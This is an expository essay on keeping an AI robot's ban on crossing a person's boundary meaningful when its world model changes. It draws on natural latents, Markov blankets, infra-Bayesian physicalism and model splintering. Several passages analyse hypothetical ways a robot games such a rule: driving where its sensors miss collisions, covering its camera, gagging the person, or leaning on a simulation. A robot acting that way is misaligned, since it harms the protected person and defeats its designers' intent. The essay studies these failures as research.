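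If every stochastic natural latent guaranteed a deterministic one, programmers could run the easier test and still use the strong theorem. An August 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gave a proof, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how their counterexamples led to the discovery that one step of the proof could produce an unlimited error.

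In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, David Lorell published a new proof in *Redux* that some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified it. Commenters have since reduced the factor to 96, proved that it cannot be lower than about 1.948, and extended the result to any number of observations. One commenter posted a counterexample, found by an AI model, to a stronger version that requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one.

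The size of the factor matters for a constraint. If a test finds a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.96 bits. For a yes-or-no question about Ada, that is almost no guarantee. If the true factor is close to 2, as numerical experiments suggest, the error would be at most about 0.02 bits.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, condensation, may suit a body better than a single latent does. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (March 2026) explains that it allows a separate latent for every group of observations. One latent could describe where Ada's whole body is, and another could describe where her left hand is relative to it. In a perfect condensation, any single observation in a group determines that group's latent. If two models have perfect condensations of the same observations,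 each latent in one is a function of the other's latents for the same group and for any larger groups that contain it. Wentworth and Lorell's agreement between natural latents is the special case with one group.

So the position of Ada's hand might translate, provided the position of her body translates with it. Real models will have imperfect condensations, in which information about the hand leaks into neighbouring latents. Eisenstat has a theorem for this case too, but its guarantee is weaker, and recovering the same information may take a larger group of latents.

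### Whether different minds converge

The theorem applies only to models that meet its conditions. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which is separate, is that the world is full of concepts that many kinds of minds will come to use. If it is true, a new model will probably represent persons in a form that is easy to find.

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence from babies and neural networks. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can recognise, and researchers can sometimes merge parts of different networks successfully. The theorem may explain this. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains everything the observations have in common, so a system with limited room for information would benefit from using it.

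*SharedSAE* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes one dictionary of features that fits the internal activity of several language models. An accurate description of a feature in one model largely carries over to the others, and a feature tends to play related roles in different models. But the results do not show that a feature has the same effects in every model. For Ada's constraint, it would not be enough for two models to have a feature labelled "person" if that feature affected decisions in only one of them.

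*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives reasons for caution about the proposal that neural networks are converging on one representation of reality. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the usual similarity scores can rise as models grow, even if the models are not learning the same structure. After correcting for this, Gröger and colleagues found no consistent trend towards the same overall arrangement of items, but larger models did increasingly agree about which items are close neighbours.

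*An ontology of representations* argues that the remaining convergence arises because AI systems train on photographs, text and code that people made at a human scale. Adding satellite images and medical scans doesn't remove the human influence, because people designed the instruments and decided what to record. The post accepts Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics, but doubts that the important concepts generally meet its conditions. A commenter replied that "just shared data" is too weak an explanation, and reported that a pattern of co-occurrence found in text also appeared in data on gene activity. *Abstractions are not Natural* is more sceptical, and argues that convergence comes almost entirely from similarities between the systems themselves.

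*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that minds that learn from similar data under similar pressures will often develop the same concepts, but that a change in the data or the training may lead them to different ones. It compares such minds to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both have to swim fast. Squid live in the same water but have no backbone, and their shape is completely different. Natural latents explain some of the convergence between minds, but they don't establish which concepts a particular AI will use.

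This middle position fits the evidence best. A robot that learns mostly from human writing is likely to have a concept of a person, whichever side is right about why. The dispute matters more once the robot starts building new models from its own experiments. If its concept of a person came from the writing and not from a need to predict its surroundings, those experiments may give it no reason to keep the concept.

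## Searching the new model for the person's boundary

Structural matching and natural latents both start from the robot's old idea of Ada's boundary and look for its counterpart in the new model. The robot could instead keep only a general definition of a boundary and search each new model for whatever fits it. This could work even if the old and new models have no concept in common.

Dalrymple's account of boundaries implies that the robot would have to repeat the search whenever it changed models. In reply to a reader's questions, he said that a boundary divides up the variables of a causal model, which simplifies a more detailed physical model, rather than physical space. If the robot starts to simplify the same physics differently, the variables that made up Ada's boundary may disappear, even though her skin has not moved.

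Dalrymple would detect a crossing by comparing two simplified models with the same variables. In one, the environment reaches Ada's inside only through her senses. The other also allows direct influences. An action pierces her boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's. A sound that damages her ears does this, but ordinary speech does not, because the first model already has a channel for it. Dalrymple thinks walling someone in with concrete would probably count too, since the simplified model represents people as able to walk to the next street. Adding more concrete around someone already trapped would not. He is unsure whether advertising counts and calls it a weak point of the concept.

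### Searching by statistics

In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin suggests that an AI might find people's boundaries by causal discovery, which means working out what causes what from data or experiments. Lakin asked a researcher in the field whether causal discovery could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as "yeah possibly".

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, describes a program that attempts something similar without experiments. Its input is a set of unlabelled measurements recorded over time, and it works as follows:

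1. Drop the variables that show too little activity.
2. Sort the rest into groups that share a lot of mutual information.
3. Test whether a Markov blanket separates each group's inside from everything else, allowing a small leak.
4. If the test fails, reduce the number of groups and try again.
5. Label the variables in each group as sensory, active or internal.

Zarncke tested the program on simple simulated machines that shared an environment. When the machines interacted or used the same resources, the program quickly merged them into a single agent. It also merged machines that behaved identically, such as solar panels in different places responding to the sun. It tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so Zarncke redesigned the machines to avoid rare changes.

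If Ada and her carer talk all day, the program might treat them as one agent, and the carer's decisions would then look like Ada's own. If Ada sat still throughout the recording, the program might drop her at the first step. Zarncke says that the method does not yet discover agents in real data. The number of combinations to check grows very quickly with the number of variables, and nobody can record everything that happens inside a human.

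Memory causes a further difficulty because, as Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal blankets*, the usual definition of a Markov blanket compares the inside and the outside at a single moment. Suppose Ada remembers last night's storm, and fallen branches still lie in the garden. Her brain and the garden share information even if nothing she now perceives or does reveals it, so her senses and actions are not an exact blanket. Critch's measure of infiltration avoids this problem because it treats what is already in her mind as known.

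### Searching by experiment

Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they adapt, so their method searches for agents by changing things and watching for a response. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It slips on ice and goes the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left gets it 30%.

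The experimenter changes the odds and lets the mouse learn about it. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, the mouse starts choosing left. In further experiments, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position mattered only as a means. If its choice no longer affects where it goes, it stops responding to changes in the cheese as well. The procedure therefore classifies the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the goal. By contrast, a rock blocking a pipe would not change its shape if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

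Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives a correct description under five assumptions. One is that every agent always makes the best available choice, but people do not always do so. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds real decisions but may also report false ones. For a rule that protects people, a false report is usually safer than a missed person. The paper's tests all use examples worked out by reasoning, not measurements of a real system.

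In one of these examples, a human and a robot share a goal, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. A robot designed to share Ada's goals would therefore count as part of Ada, and nothing it did to her would cross a boundary between them. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this, perhaps by using differences in what each agent remembers.

Under this definition, whether something counts as an agent also depends on the period considered. An installed thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on unchanged if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Ada cannot respond to anything under anaesthetic either, so a search limited to the hour of her operation would miss her while a surgeon was cutting into her.

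*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the procedure for giving different answers about essentially the same model. It finds an agent if the model has separate variables for the rules that govern its other variables, and otherwise finds none. The paper instead proposes a graded measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. This would remove one arbitrary choice, but a prohibition would still need a cut-off to determine who is protected.

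### How the level of detail matters

Suppose Ada's boundary is a single bit, B, that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Her inside, V, is a copy of B that is wrong 10% of the time. The environment, E, is another copy with the same error rate, and the errors are independent. Once you know B, you can learn nothing more about V from E, so B is an exact Markov blanket.

Now suppose the robot's new model leaves out B and keeps only a copy of it that is sometimes wrong. The table shows how much information V and E share once you know that copy:

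| What the new model keeps | Information that V and E still share (bits) |
|---|---|
| B itself | 0 |
| A copy that is right 99% of the time | 0.003 |
| A copy that is right 90% of the time | 0.091 |
| Nothing | 0.320 |

Nothing has happened to Ada, but with the 90% copy her blanket is no longer exact. A search that allows a leak of up to 0.1 bits would accept it, while one that allows only 0.05 bits would find no boundary there.

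Losing detail about the inside can do the opposite and hide a real crossing. If the new model records that Ada wants a drink but not which one, the device under her chair appears to have no effect on her. A less detailed description of V never shares more information with E than the full description does.

The number of agents an experiment finds can also depend on the model's level of detail. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how well each will turn out. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, and a coarser model contains one. They consider both models accurate.

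*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a blanket exists with a number from 0 to 1 at each point in space, which measures how well a local blanket separates the inside from the outside. This describes leaky boundaries better, but the number would still depend on which variables the robot's model contained.

### The grasshopper

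In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Demski presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that Markov blankets cannot follow an agent that moves freely. Later discussion used a grasshopper as the example. In a model with one variable for each small region of space at each moment, the grasshopper may jump left or right, depending on what startles it.

In this kind of model, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables for the whole model, so it cannot depend on which way the grasshopper jumps. A set that surrounds the landing place on the left contains only grass when the grasshopper jumps right. A set that surrounds both places always contains the grasshopper and some grass. No fixed set contains only the grasshopper unless the grasshopper stays still or moves along a predictable path. The same problem arises with Ada when she might leave her chair for either end of the corridor.

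One could give the model a variable that tracks the grasshopper itself wherever it goes. But Demski pointed out that someone who could build such a model would already have found the grasshopper and would not need the blanket.

John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity calculated from the model's basic variables, not just a set of those variables, as long as it makes the inside and the outside independent. For example, the robot could calculate Ada's skin temperature from different regions of space as she moves. Demski withdrew the argument, saying it had wrongly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

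The reply means that a search must cover much more, because one can calculate far more quantities from a model than it has variables. Knowing that skin temperature belongs to a blanket also does not tell the robot where the skin is. Wentworth agreed that the simplest version of the idea does not specify the agent's location. A commenter on Lakin's post suggested describing the grasshopper by its own properties, such as its hunger and its distance from the light. Lakin asked how an AI would find those properties.

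It is also unclear whether such a blanket would have the right causes and effects. Critch's definition needs a boundary with inputs and outputs, and Demski doubted that one could recover inputs and outputs from quantities with no connection to a causal model. A commenter proposed building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, so that every intervention in the simple model corresponds to interventions in the physical model. This resembles Dalrymple's picture, but someone still has to find the simpler model. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) is part of later work on blankets that change over time.

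According to Lakin's summary of the original objection, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski knows of no suitable framework but sees no fundamental reason why one could not exist. Three other alignment researchers told Lakin they strongly disagreed with the objection.

### Too many boundaries

A successful search is likely to find far more boundaries than there are people. Rosas and colleagues prove that any division of a system into two parts has a "causal blanket", the smallest summary of each part's past that captures its influence on the other part's future. Having a causal blanket therefore doesn't distinguish a person from any other part of a system.

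They therefore propose a score for how badly a division fits the picture of an agent that perceives and acts. The score is the information that the two parts' next states share, given the entire past of both. A score of zero means the division fits perfectly. However, the score can also rise because the measurements are too far apart in time, so a new model with longer time steps might rank Ada's possible boundaries differently.

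Bruineberg and colleagues show that the usual way of finding a blanket starts by choosing what is inside it. In one of Friston's simulations, a soup of particles settles into a stable pattern. The program takes the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and then computes their blanket. It counts only electrochemical influences, not the simulation's mechanical forces.

This method can also put the wrong things in the blanket. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the hammer and the patient's brain can both affect the same nerves in the spine, so the hammer becomes part of the blanket around the brain's command to move the leg. A surgeon's knife could likewise become part of the boundary that is supposed to keep it out.

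Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a blanket's location depends partly on choices made by the person who builds the model, so detecting a blanket isn't enough to establish where an organism ends. The programmers could rule out most of the wrong boundaries by specifying that Ada's brain is inside. But "Ada's brain" is a term in the old model, so the robot would have to find her brain in the new model before it could look for her boundary.

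The philosopher Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, accepts that there are many boundaries and that they change. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes are the same animal, but no single blanket lasts through its whole life. People acquire spectacles, pacemakers and artificial lenses, and Clark suggests that perhaps only a surgeon would care about the boundary between a new lens and the rest of the eye. In his view no blanket is privileged in itself, and the one we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

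To write a rule about boundaries, we have to decide what we want to protect. Most people would want Ada's pacemaker inside her boundary and her chair outside it, though both support her body. Abel and colleagues note that moving an agent's boundary can change other important facts about the agent. For example, if Ada's boundary included a phone that answered messages for her, the phone's replies might count as her decisions.

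### Which boundary is Ada's

A rule that protects everybody equally must distinguish people from bacteria, thermostats and companies. A robot that protected every boundary it found could not clean a bathroom, because cleaning kills bacteria. The rule does not need to distinguish Ada from Ben unless it makes exceptions for consent, since Ada's agreement to an operation does not permit a surgeon to operate on Ben.

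Arbital's entry on ontology identification suggests ways for an agent to find diamonds in a new model, which the programmers could adapt to find people. For diamonds, they could describe a carbon atom by its parts and bonds, and have a program search each new model for anything that matches. A person might similarly be described as something that perceives, acts, remembers and adapts. A description general enough to apply in any ontology will probably also fit a dog or another robot, but one that mentions neurons may not work in a model that doesn't include them.

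The agent could also identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. To find Ada, the robot would look for whatever caused the photographs of her in its files. This could distinguish her from Ben even if both fit the description of a person. But a photograph has many causes, including the lamp, the camera and the photographer, so the robot would have to combine the two methods and look for a person whose face produced the image.

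If several candidates remain, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers instead of averaging over the possibilities. That requires the robot to find the programmers in its new model, which could fail for the same reason as its search for Ada. A direct line to them, such as a text channel that works the same way whatever the robot believes, would avoid this problem, but the programmers would still have to understand the model well enough to answer.

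The robot could also use Ada's last known position. If it knows she was in her chair when it changed models, it can select the person-sized boundary it now finds there and follow it. Her position helps the search in the same way that a known pair of states helps structural matching. This works only if the search finds a boundary around Ada alone, rather than around Ada and her chair together.

### Restricting models in advance

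The programmers could make the search easier by limiting the form of the robot's models before they switch it on. Arbital discusses giving an agent a "transparent prior", which restricts it to hypotheses in a language the programmers can read. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables affect which others from one moment to the next. Such networks can represent any computer program with limited memory, and they make it possible to ask what caused a picture. But a network might predict the world by simulating some other program, and its parts would then be as hard to interpret as that program's.

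Arbital therefore describes a hypothetical, richer language of objects, causes and categories. The hope is that the simplest accurate hypothesis in this language would already contain a category for diamonds. The programmers would only have to find it, perhaps as category number 803,844. In Ada's case, they would look for a category of persons.

How much accuracy the agent loses depends on whether the language can describe the truth. Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is its length in bits. A standard result then limits the agent's total extra prediction error, over its whole life, to the length of the true hypothesis. If the readable version of the truth is 100 bits longer, this limit rises by only 100 bits. That increase is small for an agent with unlimited computing power, but a real robot might need a cruder model if the readable one ran too slowly.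 If the language cannot describe the truth at all, the errors may never stop, or the agent may adopt a bizarre explanation, as AIXI-atomic did.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says it might be a good idea to "bake in" something like boundaries to an AI's meta-ontology, the general form that all its models share. The AI would then be more likely to have people among the objects in its models. He thinks this might also help it model the world at several scales, for example by dividing a fluid into cells and tracking the flow between them.

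Requiring exact boundaries would make the robot's predictions worse wherever real boundaries leak. In the earlier example with the 90% copy of B, a model that had to treat V and E as independent given the copy would lose 0.091 bits of accuracy on each prediction. If the robot made one such prediction every second, with fresh bits each time, it would lose 100 bits in under 20 minutes, and the loss would keep growing.

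The programmers could instead allow models without boundaries but give them a lower initial weight. A penalty of 100 bits would reduce accuracy only slightly in the long run. But in the same example, the evidence would overcome it in about 20 minutes, and the robot would then switch to a model without Ada's boundary. A firm requirement would keep some boundary in the model, with a continuing loss of accuracy, but neither approach guarantees that the boundary is in the right place.

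Dalrymple's main plan was for people to help build the AI's ontology. The general form of the models could then be neutral, describing only causes and effects, and a separate layer of interpretation would pick out the things with boundaries. This limits the models' accuracy to what people can build and check. People may also need to inspect the model again whenever its ontology changes, so a robot that found a better model overnight might have to wait for them before using it around Ada.

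## Stating the constraint in terms meant to survive any new physics

Under the methods described so far, the robot has to translate the old term or search for Ada again whenever it changes its model. The programmers could avoid this by writing the rule in a vocabulary that no discovery changes. Candidates include the robot's own sensor readings and the computations that the universe carries out. Abram Demski doubts that values need a basic vocabulary at all, and would attach them to events as the agent conceives them.

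### Sensor readings

AIXI's reward arrives on an input channel, so no discovery in physics can leave its goal undefined. If the evidence begins to favour quantum physics, AIXI gives more weight to those of its unreadable programs that predict quantum observations, as it would after any other surprise. Stuart Armstrong points out that nothing in the algorithm marks this change as unusual. This is a drawback, because a change of ontology is a good time for an agent to be cautious or ask for help, and AIXI cannot detect one.

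De Blanc's objection that the reward is only a proxy still applies. He adds that humans and other animals rely only partly on this sort of reinforcement learning.

Koen Holtman made a narrower proposal in a comment on Armstrong's work. The agent may revise its model freely, but its reward function refers only to a few terms that every later model must also contain. To keep their meaning fixed, these terms should directly represent possible readings from the agent's physical sensors or commands to its motors. Holtman calls this very good design practice, already common in machine learning.

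A rule about motor commands, such as "Never drive faster than walking pace", keeps its meaning under any physics, and the robot cannot get round it by covering its camera. But the same slow push that moves a trolley could send Ada down the stairs, and a rule that mentions only the motors must permit both or forbid both.

A rule about sensor readings protects the appearance of Ada's safety. Suppose the robot may not follow any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of a *recorded* collision with her, where:

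chance of a recorded collision = chance of a collision × chance that the sensors record it

The robot has a touch sensor on its front bumper but none at the back. If it drives forwards past Ada's chair, it has a 5% chance of hitting her, and the sensor would record 98% of such collisions. The chance of a recorded collision is 4.9%, so the rule forbids the plan. If the robot reverses past her, it is just as likely to hit her, but its other sensors would record only 1% of the collisions. The chance of a recorded collision is then 0.05%, so the rule allows the robot to reverse.

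Requiring the camera to stay on and uncovered would not be enough. A photograph of an empty corridor, fixed in front of the lens, produces the same readings as an empty corridor, so no rule about readings alone can separate the two cases. The vocabulary of readings survives new physics, but it also depends on the hardware, and someone who replaces the touch sensor with an infrared camera will have to translate the rule.

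Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, discusses the same weakness in her interview with Filan on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP. People care about someone's suffering even if they never see it, but an agent whose losses depend only on its observations and actions cannot. Such an agent also misjudges which hypotheses are plausible. If somebody throws a towel over its camera, it may consider the hypothesis "when every pixel is black, a constant of physics changes", which is short when the world is described through the agent's inputs, and therefore fairly plausible to it. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, because the camera is a complicated object with no special place in the laws of nature. The agent might likewise take seriously the idea that nobody can get hurt while its camera is covered.

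### Computations

In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that describe the world from no particular viewpoint. Such an agent knows its own source code and locates itself in the world by working out where that code is running. Its values are defined over what the universe computes. They therefore never refer to the ontology of any particular physical hypothesis, whether that consists of atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet. When a reader asked how the theory solves the ontology identification problem, Kosoy answered that computations are the correct ontology under the theory, which provides ways of translating other ontologies into it.

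The theory starts from a set Γ of "computational universes". Each one gives a result for every computation, and most contain mistakes. For example, 7×9 is 63 in one and 42 in another.

The history of the physical universe rules some sheets out. If a working calculator has displayed the answer to 7×9, every sheet that still fits has the answer 63, and the universe has instantiated, or run, that computation. If sheets with the answers 16 and 42 both still fit, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so nobody has ever worked it out, even in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

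The sheets also cover questions about people, such as how Ada's brain, described neuron by neuron, would respond to the exact sensations of a needle entering her arm. If all the sheets that fit the world's history give the same precise answer, the universe has computed her response, which in this theory is what it means for Ada to feel the needle. The robot can predict that an injection would hurt without running that computation, which is needed only for the full detail of her response.

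The **bridge transform** turns beliefs about physics into beliefs about which computations run. It starts with the robot's joint belief about answer sheets and physical histories, and adds to each possibility a set α of sheets that the physical history does not distinguish. The correct sheet must belong to α, and replacing it with any other sheet in α, with the physical history unchanged, must give a possibility that the original belief allows. For example, a sheet with the answer 42 does not fit a history in which a working calculator shows 63, so α cannot contain sheets with both answers.

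Kosoy told Filan, informally, that the universe is running a program if the universe would look different depending on the program's output. Suppose that in the robot's model, Ada's answer to a surgeon affects only whether the surgeon operates, which has a probability of 90% if she would agree and 30% if she would refuse. These two distributions overlap by 40%, so the probability that the universe is *not* computing her answer is at most 40%. If the surgeon always did what Ada said, there would be no overlap and the robot could be sure that the computation was running.

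For this to work, the robot must treat the output as open. An ordinary Bayesian agent that is certain of every answer has no alternatives to compare, so under the transform practically every program would count as running. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by using a set of probability distributions, treating none as more likely than another, and choosing the action with the best worst-case expectation. Critch's measure of infiltration shrank as the robot got better at predicting its surroundings, but here Ada still counts as present when the robot predicts her well. If the robot became certain of her exact response, that response would count, under the theory, as something the universe has computed.

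### Forbidding a computation

We can now write a small constraint for Ada using two computations: her reply when a nurse asks permission for an injection, and her response to the needle. A loss function assigns higher numbers to worse outcomes. Here the loss is 1 if the universe runs her response to the needle without also running her reply with "yes" as the output, and 0 otherwise.

The theory's original version cannot use this rule. According to Kosoy, the agents it describes can never prefer that a program not run. Their loss must stay the same or fall as the universe runs more programs, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. This restriction exists because the original bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, since any description of the world might leave out finer detail. Kosoy told Filan, for example, that things beneath quantum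 fields might encode many suffering humans without our knowing. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it must assume that anything it wants to prevent is already happening.

The table shows what this does to the rule if Ada would refuse the injection:

| What the universe runs | Loss under the rule | Loss the robot must plan for |
|---|---|---|
| Neither computation | 0 | 1 |
| Only her reply | 0 | 1 |
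| Only her response to the needle | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Injecting her and leaving her alone both have a loss of 1. If the programmers treat a loss of 1 as forbidden, the robot is paralysed, and if they tell it to minimise the loss, it has no reason to respect her refusal. The theory was left open to finer physics so that the rule would survive any discovery, but that openness makes the rule useless.

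One could turn the prohibition into a goal, so that the loss falls if the universe runs a computation of Ada having an undisturbed afternoon. This obeys the monotonicity principle, but the theory treats a thing and a simulation of it as equally valuable, and in the loss functions that Kosoy and Appel construct, the best version the universe runs determines the score. A robot could therefore simulate one pleasant afternoon for Ada and then do anything to the real Ada without worsening the score. Kosoy and Appel see a related danger in an AI that creates several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, though they think it would usually have no incentive to do so.

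They called the principle odd and listed several possible responses, including accepting its consequences. A 2025 follow-up, with mathematics by Kosoy, removed the principle by using a **conservative bridge transform**. This keeps the possibilities in which α is as large as the evidence allows, so the universe runs no more programs than it has to. A robot that uses the transform can conclude that a program is not running, and the loss function can take any form, including Ada's rule.

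The drawback is that a more detailed model can now reveal possibilities that the robot had ruled out. Suppose the robot again uses a chart of blocked cells to predict what will happen in the corridor. The chart is the same however Ada would respond to a needle, so the conservative transform leads the robot to conclude that the universe is not computing her response. The rule is again vacuously satisfied and permits the injection. The robot's other hypotheses may include her brain, but they protect her only to the extent that the robot still believes them.

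Quantum mechanics is an obvious test for a theory meant to survive new physics, since the original version assumed a universe with an ordinary set of possible states. Kosoy described to Filan a preliminary solution in which the universe measures every quantity at once, each with its usual quantum probabilities, and the agent assumes nothing about how the results are correlated. Several proofs in this work rely on the monotonicity principle, so it is not yet clear how well the solution works with the conservative transform. Neither version has the developed theory of learning needed to show that an agent that starts out ignorant would find out which computations are running.

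### What the rule leaves out

The language of computations works well for Ada's experiences and decisions, and it can even describe the device hidden under her chair. If her own program would output a request for coffee given everything she perceives, but the device makes her ask for tea, then what happens in the corridor does not match that output.

A rule about Ada's program protects her skin and her home only through the computations they affect. Suppose a surgeon takes an extra tissue sample while she is under anaesthetic, and the wound heals without changing anything she ever feels, thinks or does. Her program receives the same inputs as it would have without the theft, so under the rule no boundary has been crossed. The same is true if a robot walks through her house while she is out and leaves no trace, yet most people would call both acts violations.

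The programmers could try to write the rule so that it still refers to a person's body under new physics. Kosoy explains to Filan that an agent that wants paperclips would choose a model of physics in which paperclips are well defined, then care about whether the universe runs the computations that make up that model. A rule about skin could work the same way, with today's biology as the model. But real bodies follow any such model only approximately, and if the universe never runs exactly those computations, the rule may again refer to nothing. Kosoy and Appel also leave open what to do when the chosen model involves chance.

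In this theory the universe either runs a computation or does not, and the number of copies has no meaning, so under a prohibition a second identical offence adds nothing. Kosoy defends ignoring the number of copies by asking where one copy would end and the next begin. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies of a program, but it is much less clear how many copies run on one machine that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. If a developer had once simulated Ada receiving exactly this injection, with the same memories, the universe would already have run the forbidden computation, and giving her the real injection would add no violation. An exact match is very unlikely to occur by accident, but a rule that protects people should not depend on nobody having made one deliberately.

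Finally, the programmers have to specify which program is Ada. An agent that cares only about itself can use its own source code, which a computer program can obtain, but nobody has Ada's source code. A scan detailed enough to supply it would expose her more completely than most of the crossings the rule is meant to prevent, and an error in one connection might yield a program that the universe never runs. The programmers could instead describe a family of programs similar enough to count as Ada, but they would then have to decide how much she can change through illness, medication or age and still be the same person. Either way, the robot would not have to find Ada again in each new physics, but the programmers would have to define her fully in advance.

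### Events without a base level

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues against a view it calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe, and a computable function assigns each configuration a value. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function must detect them in the arrangement of quarks. When a new theory of physics changes what the configurations are, the function no longer applies to anything.

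Demski starts from the agent instead. Its beliefs are about whatever it can think about, and it infers both tables and quarks from experience. He uses Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, which assigns probabilities and values to events, such as "Ada's boundary is crossed". The framework doesn't require complete worlds, because it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail. The robot could therefore learn that Ada consists of quantum fields without having to recalculate the value of injuring her starting from those fields.

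The framework also suits permanent prohibitions. In Demski's example, an agent may press a button on any day and incurs a large penalty if it never does. No program can calculate the value of an infinite history in which nobody presses the button, because it would have to keep reading forever. A rule that the robot must *never* cross Ada's boundary has the same structure. If a program classified a history as free of crossings after reading a million days, it would give the same result for a history in which the robot broke into her room the next day. If values must be a computable function of complete histories, the robot has to give less and less weight to crossings in the distant future. In Demski's approach, the robot only needs a probability that it will ever cross her boundary, which it updates over time.

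A reviewer of the essay replied that this probability can also be impossible to compute. Suppose the event happens on the day that a randomly chosen computer program halts, if it ever does. Anyone who could calculate the chance that the event ever happens could solve problems that no program can solve. The reviewer agreed that the problem of ontology is real, but thought the framework offered only a hint of a solution, because Demski does not specify what language the agent uses to describe events or how it should revise the values of those events.

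### What keeps an event's meaning fixed

That gap matters for Ada. Jeffrey and Bolker's framework requires only that values fit together. If two events *X* and *Y* cannot both happen, the value of "*X* or *Y*" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

*U*(*X* or *Y*) = (*P*(*X*)*U*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)*U*(*Y*)) / (*P*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*))

Suppose a robot assigns "Ada's boundary is crossed" a value of −100. Its new model divides this event into two equally likely kinds, in which either a needle enters her arm or a scanner reads her thoughts. Assigning −100 to each satisfies the formula, but so does assigning −200 to the needle and 0 to the scanner, since both pairs average −100. With the second assignment, the robot's values are coherent but include no penalty for reading her thoughts.

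Demski's preferred version replaces these axioms with logical induction, a method for reasoning under uncertainty about both mathematics and the world. The agent may revise its expectations in any way, as long as nobody can easily exploit them with a series of bets that guarantees it a loss. This does not stop drift either. If "Ada" gradually comes to mean her entry in the hospital register, the robot can hold consistent beliefs and values about the register, and nobody will be able to profit from the change by betting against the robot.

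Vacuous satisfaction even counts as good behaviour in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), one attraction of the framework is "austerity", meaning that the agent considers only events it thinks are possible. Once the robot is certain that there are no persons, it no longer considers the event "Ada's boundary is crossed" or assigns it a value. Leonard Savage's older framework makes an agent rank even acts that it considers absurd, such as one that starts a nuclear war if it rains. This is usually a fault, but it might help a prohibition, because the robot would still have a ranking to use if it later decided that persons exist.

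Something outside the rules of coherence therefore has to fix the meaning. The programmers could require that certain observations, such as Ada shouting "stop", always count as evidence of a crossing. This is better than making her silence the goal, which a robot could achieve by gagging her. If her shout is only evidence, a robot that gagged her would attribute her silence to the gag and would not conclude that all was well. The programmers could also tie the crossing to a natural latent, where a suitable one exists. But each choice builds in a judgement about what her boundary is, and a later model may not contain the evidence they chose.

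Demski would let the agent learn from many kinds of feedback, including people's abstract judgements about what is valuable. He accepts that coherence is not enough, because an agent could put off pressing the button for ever while coherently expecting to press it soon. He treats how people could correct such an agent as an open problem in alignment. A robot might put off removing a hidden tracker from Ada's coat in the same way. She could correct the robot if she found the tracker, but feedback cannot correct a boundary crossing that nobody has noticed.

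## Deciding what the old constraint left open

A translated rule can agree with the original in every case the programmers had in mind and still leave new cases undecided. The programmers who told the robot not to cross Ada's boundary were probably thinking of injuries and break-ins. A more detailed model may also include the carbon dioxide she breathes in and the activity of each part of her brain. The old rule never had to cover these, so someone has to decide how the rule applies to them.

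### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong calls this problem model splintering. A concept splinters when a better model divides the cases it covered, making it unclear how to apply the concept. For example, in the simplest model of gases, a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure is a single kind of situation. A more accurate model includes the size of the molecules, so the same description covers litres of nitrogen, oxygen and other gases, which behave slightly differently from one another.

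Armstrong describes a model by three things:

- its features, which are properties such as temperature, colour or shape;
- its environments, which are the combinations of features for which the model is supposed to work;
- a probability distribution over the environments, which predicts some features from others.

A refinement is a new model that covers all the old environments and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy. Several new environments may correspond to one old environment, and a map, *q*, leads from each of them back to it by ignoring the added detail. A refactoring of an old reward function, *R*, is a new function, *R*′, that gives the same score wherever the map applies:

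*R*′(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

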